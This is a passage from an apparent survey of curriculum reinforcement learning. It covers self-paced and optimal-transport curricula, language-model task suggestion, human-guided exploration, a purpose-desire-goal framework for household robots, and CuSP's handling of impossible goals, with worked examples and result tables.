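Some users can say how often they will need each kind of task. *Self-Paced Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) builds on the observation that designers usually know this distribution and can choose different tasks for training. *Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea into a method that works with many learning algorithms.

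Their method describes each task by a few numbers, c, such as the width and position of a gate that the agent must pass through. The user supplies a target distribution μ(c), and the curriculum chooses a practice distribution p(c) to maximise

J(p, π) − α KL(p ‖ μ)

J(p, π) is the current policy's average return on the practice tasks. KL measures how far the practice distribution p is from the user's, and α sets how heavily that distance is penalised. The algorithm alternates between training the policy on p and adjusting p. With a small α, it favours tasks on which the agent already does well. As α grows, p moves towards the user's tasks. A limit on how much p can change in one update prevents sudden jumps based on a few lucky attempts.

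Suppose the user needs an agent to pass a narrow gate 90% of the time and a wide one 10% of the time. A beginner earns 10 at the wide gate and nothing at the narrow one. For a fixed α, the best practice distribution gives each gate a share proportional to

μ(c) × e^(return/α)

| α | Practice at the wide gate | Practice at the narrow gate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 6% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 50 | 12% | 88% |

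Once the agent earns 10 at both gates, the shares are 10% and 90% at any α, so practice matches the user's needs exactly.

Klink and colleagues tested their method on a similar task, in which the agent steers a sliding dot across a frictionless floor and through a particular narrow gate. In one version, the curriculum could vary only the gate. In another, it could also vary the friction, although the user's task had none. A third test used a robot arm that had to catch balls thrown to many different places. The table shows the average final reward over 20 runs with one of the learning algorithms they tried.

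| Practice tasks | Gate, friction fixed | Gate, friction varies | Catching balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced | 9.02 | 9.35 | 53.9 |
| Chosen by learning progress | 5.24 | 2.34 | 46.5 |
| Of intermediate difficulty | 1.39 | 0.50 | 42.6 |
| Random | 1.34 | 0.53 | Not reported |
| The user's tasks only | 2.47 | 2.46 | 22.1 |

In the gate task, most of the curricula without a target did worse than no curriculum, and with a second learning algorithm all of them did. The user's task was a tiny fraction of what the curriculum could set, so most practice on other tasks was a poor use of time. In ball catching, where the user's tasks covered a wide range, every curriculum roughly doubled the reward. Giving a curriculum a target therefore seems to help most when the target is narrow.

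The practice tasks changed as the method intended. Agents first practised with wide gates in many positions. The gates then narrowed and moved to the right place, in an order that varied between runs. In ball catching, practice first shrank to balls that flew straight to where the arm already was, then spread out. By the 200th update, two of the three runs shown had reached the full target distribution, while the third covered only half of it.

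This method favours tasks on which the agent's return is currently high, and these may not help with the target. In the gate example they do, because steering through a wide gate is good preparation for steering through a narrow one. But the method would not favour an intermediate task on which the agent still earns little, however useful that task might be.

### Closer tasks instead of a better average

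The middle row of the gate example shows another weakness. When α is 5, the agent spends 45% of its time on a gate it has mastered and 55% on one it never gets through. Its average return is a respectable 4.5, although it learns little from either gate.

*On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes self-paced learning as a search for the task distribution that is closest to the user's while keeping average performance good enough. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on a method that requires good enough performance on every practice task, not just on average, which rules out a gate the agent never gets through. The method also measures closeness by how far the practice tasks would have to move to become the user's tasks. A gate slightly wider than the target counts as close, so the agent would practise on gates of intermediate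 width.

A curriculum can take account of a user's limits in the same way. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes curricula from 2025 that balance learning progress against safety constraints when they generate intermediate tasks. A household robot, for example, might practice handling plastic cups before wine glasses.

In *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning*, Sahraei Ardakani and Song (2026) kept the original approach but replaced its slow numerical search with formulas that give each new practice distribution directly. They compared success rates on the user's tasks.

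| Task | The user's tasks only | 2020 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gate, hidden settings | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| Catching a ball | 7% | 21% | 31% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 89% | 88% | 90% |

The curriculum made little difference to landing, which agents could already learn directly. At the gate, results from direct practice varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 17 points.

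Sahraei Ardakani and Song's curriculum moves towards the user's tasks only while the agent's average return stays above a set minimum. If the agent never reaches that minimum, the curriculum never gets to those tasks. They say that even then the method would do no worse than practising the user's tasks directly. That seems too optimistic, because an agent stuck practising on wide gates gets little practice at the narrow one the user cares about.

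Both versions describe practice with a single bell-shaped distribution, and Salt and Gallagher criticise self-paced methods for relying on narrow distributions. If a user needs gates on the far left and the far right, a single bell curve that covers both puts much of the practice in the middle, where the user needs none. Sahraei Ardakani and Song suggest that future work combine several bell curves.

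### Descriptions and opinions

Many goals are hard to express as a distribution over numbers. A person can easily ask for a tidy kitchen but would struggle to list the coordinates of every cup. Language models let a curriculum use verbal descriptions of goals, along with general knowledge about what people find useful.

ELLM, a 2023 method, prompts a language model with a text description of the agent's situation to get suggestions for sensible next actions. In the game Crafter, one suggestion might be to chop a tree. The agent earns a reward when a description of what it has done is close enough in meaning to a suggestion. While practising without set tasks, these agents covered more of the sensible behaviours than agents with ordinary exploration rewards. The practice usually helped or did no harm when they later learned set tasks.

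OMNI, another method from 2023, combines learning progress with a language model's judgment of which tasks are interesting. An agent guided by learning progress alone can work through endless variations of one task, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. The language model can identify these as nearly the same task. Agents trained with both signals did better than those trained with learning progress alone.

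Neither method requires information about what a particular user wants. A language model's judgments about which tasks are sensible are based on what many people have written, so they may fit an unusual household badly even if they suit an ordinary one. For example, a robot that treats throwing away broken pottery as a sensible task would do serious damage in an archaeologist's study.

The 2026 Craftax curriculum described at the beginning is a more targeted successor, because its language model estimated which goals would prepare an agent for a goal the user had named. The guide that scored the theorem prover's exercises likewise assessed their relevance to particular problems.

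People can also give feedback during exploration. In Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a 2023 method, people compare pairs of states that an agent has reached and pick the one closer to the goal. A model trained on these comparisons selects promising states for the agent to return to and explore from. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, for example, people could judge which of two robots had less corridor left to cover.

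HuGE uses these answers only to choose where the agent explores. The agent learns how to reach places separately, from its own record of which actions led where. A mistaken answer can therefore waste exploration, but it doesn't directly reward the wrong behaviour. This helps protect against exploration rewards distorting what the agent finally does.

But people can misjudge progress too. Someone who had never seen a finger trap would probably say that a person pulling their fingers apart was closer to escaping than one pushing them together. Comparisons help most when the people making them understand the path to the goal, and may mislead an agent on the deceptive problems that made novelty attractive.

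### Purposes, desires and goals

A household robot needs a way to carry its user's wishes from one room or house to another. Baldassarre and colleagues propose a framework that separates three things:

- A purpose is what a person wants, such as fruit sorted into different containers.
- A desire is the robot's internal representation of a purpose, which should apply in any setting.
- A goal is a result that would satisfy the desire in one particular setting, such as apples in the blue bowl and pears in the basket.

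The robot's desires are either needs or missions. The designer builds in needs, such as keeping the battery charged or not hurting people. The robot learns missions, which represent what its user wants. Each desire assigns a utility to possible results, with negative utility for results to avoid.

The framework divides the problem of serving a user into two parts. One is the alignment problem, which is to give the robot a desire that matches the user's purpose. A designer could build the desire in, or the robot could infer it from examples of satisfactory results. The robot and user could also share a description in ordinary language, but Baldassarre and colleagues warn that they may interpret it differently.

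The grounding problem is to turn a desire into goals that fit the setting. A robot with the fruit-sorting mission might use its camera to find two apples, two pears and two containers on a table, then imagine an arrangement that satisfies the mission. A robot could solve the alignment problem and still fail at grounding, for instance by putting a tomato with the vegetables when its user counts it as fruit.

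How much the robot should learn depends on the user. Suppose three arrangements would satisfy the purpose, and the robot can produce them with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. A user who wants the fruit sorted in any way at all needs only one reliable arrangement, so this robot is ready. A user who will later ask for particular arrangements needs all of them. For that user, Baldassarre and colleagues propose maximising the average competence over every result that satisfies the purpose:

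∫_G R(o) do / ∫_G do

G is the set of satisfactory results, and R(o) is the robot's competence at producing result o. In the example, the average of R(o) over G is 0.6. Unlike the objective for free practice, this average covers only G, so stacking pebbles now counts only if it prepares the robot for sorting fruit.

A robot with several desires also has to choose between them. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest either a strict order, in which the robot must fully satisfy safety desires before others affect its behaviour, or priorities that change with the situation, such as weighting safety more heavily when children are present.

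The paper is theoretical and illustrates its framework with an invented scenario, not a working robot. It leaves open how a robot should learn a mission from its user, though some of the methods above could help. The network that learns to recognise the user's sample tasks does roughly what a robot would need to infer a mission from examples, but it worked with colours in simulated rooms, where each goal had an exact numerical description.

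### When the description is wrong

A purpose can easily leave something out. In an invented scenario, a robot with a need for company visits a person who smiles at it by day but is asleep at night. The user gives the robot the purpose of visiting people during the day, but it loses nothing by visiting at night, so the user adds a purpose with a utility of −10 for waking people up. The user also adds a reward of up to 1 for recharging at night, hoping the robot will spend less of the day at its charger. If the robot recharges and visits someone on the same night, its total is −10 + 1 = −9. But it still loses nothing by recharging during the day, so the user may need another rule.

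In *It Takes Four to Tango*, Du, Abbeel and Grover (2022) tested a different kind of mistake, in which the user's description includes impossible goals. Their method, Curriculum Self Play (CuSP), extends the regret-based teaching used in PAIRED. It has two teachers, each paired with a student, and each teacher is rewarded with its own student's return minus the other student's return on the same goal. The teachers choose goals from a range that the user supplies.

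In one task, a simulated robot arm had to bring a ball to a target position. Du and colleagues added a third coordinate to every goal, with values from −1 to 1, although the environment didn't allow movement in that dimension. They compared CuSP with a teacher that aims for intermediate difficulty and one that picks goals at random. The added coordinate affected agents trained with CuSP least and agents trained on random goals most.

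This is expected from the formulas. If the arm can reach only goals whose third coordinate is within 0.05 of zero, 95% of random goals are impossible, and the random teacher wastes that share of practice. A CuSP teacher, like PAIRED's, gains nothing from impossible goals. The result comes from one task and three runs per method, and it covers only mistakes that the agents can expose by failing.

A goal can also be possible but unwanted. In the gate task, for example, agents could improve at steering on rough floors that the user didn't have. When the curriculum could vary friction, the average reward with practice chosen by learning progress fell from 5.24 to 2.34, while self-paced practice, which had the user's distribution to return to, lost nothing. A regret-based teacher might be misled here too, since one student can be better than the other on a rough floor, but Du and colleagues didn't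 test this.

The protection depends on how accurate the user's distribution is. If the user enters the wrong position for the gate, self-paced learning will train the agent at the wrong gate, and every measure inside the curriculum will still look excellent. When the curriculum varies something the agent can't see, as with the hidden settings in the 2026 experiments, the designer also needs the causal check described earlier.

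A description can also be too narrow. Du and colleagues let their teachers choose goals from one region, then tested the students on goals outside it. Their method, CuSP, generally matched or outperformed the others in five simulated environments. When a two-legged walker had to reach a place far to the right of the practice region, only the students trained with CuSP succeeded. So a somewhat narrow description can still work, at least when the tasks it leaves out are harder versions of those it includes.

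A goal position also doesn't specify how the agent should move. The walker's goal specified only where its torso should end up, and it learned to run fast partly by using its torso. A user who wanted it to stay on its feet would have had to specify that too.

A broader description would not always help. Du and colleagues point out that specifying a range of goals lets people leave out undesirable ones, whereas a system that invents goals freely may need someone to filter them afterwards. A user who widens the range to include every task they forgot might also bring back goals that involve the forbidden room.

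| What the user supplies | Method | Benefit shown | What still stands in for the user's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample tasks | Setter-solver with a desired-goal penalty | Faster learning of colour pairs that direct practice never taught, but a slower start at merging objects | Predicted difficulty, variety and resemblance to the samples |
| A distribution of tasks | Self-paced learning | Success at the narrow gate rose from 37% to 99% or more | Current return and closeness to the stated distribution |
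| A range of allowed goals | CuSP | Least affected by an impossible coordinate | The difference between two students' returns |
| A named goal or general description | Language models that suggest or rank tasks | 44% success at reaching the Craftax dungeon, compared with 2% | The model's idea of what is useful or interesting |
| Comparisons between states | HuGE | Guidance for exploration that doesn't directly reward wrong behaviour | People's impression of which state is closer to the goal |
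| Purposes, through examples, rules or words | The purpose framework | None measured | The robot's internal version of the purpose |
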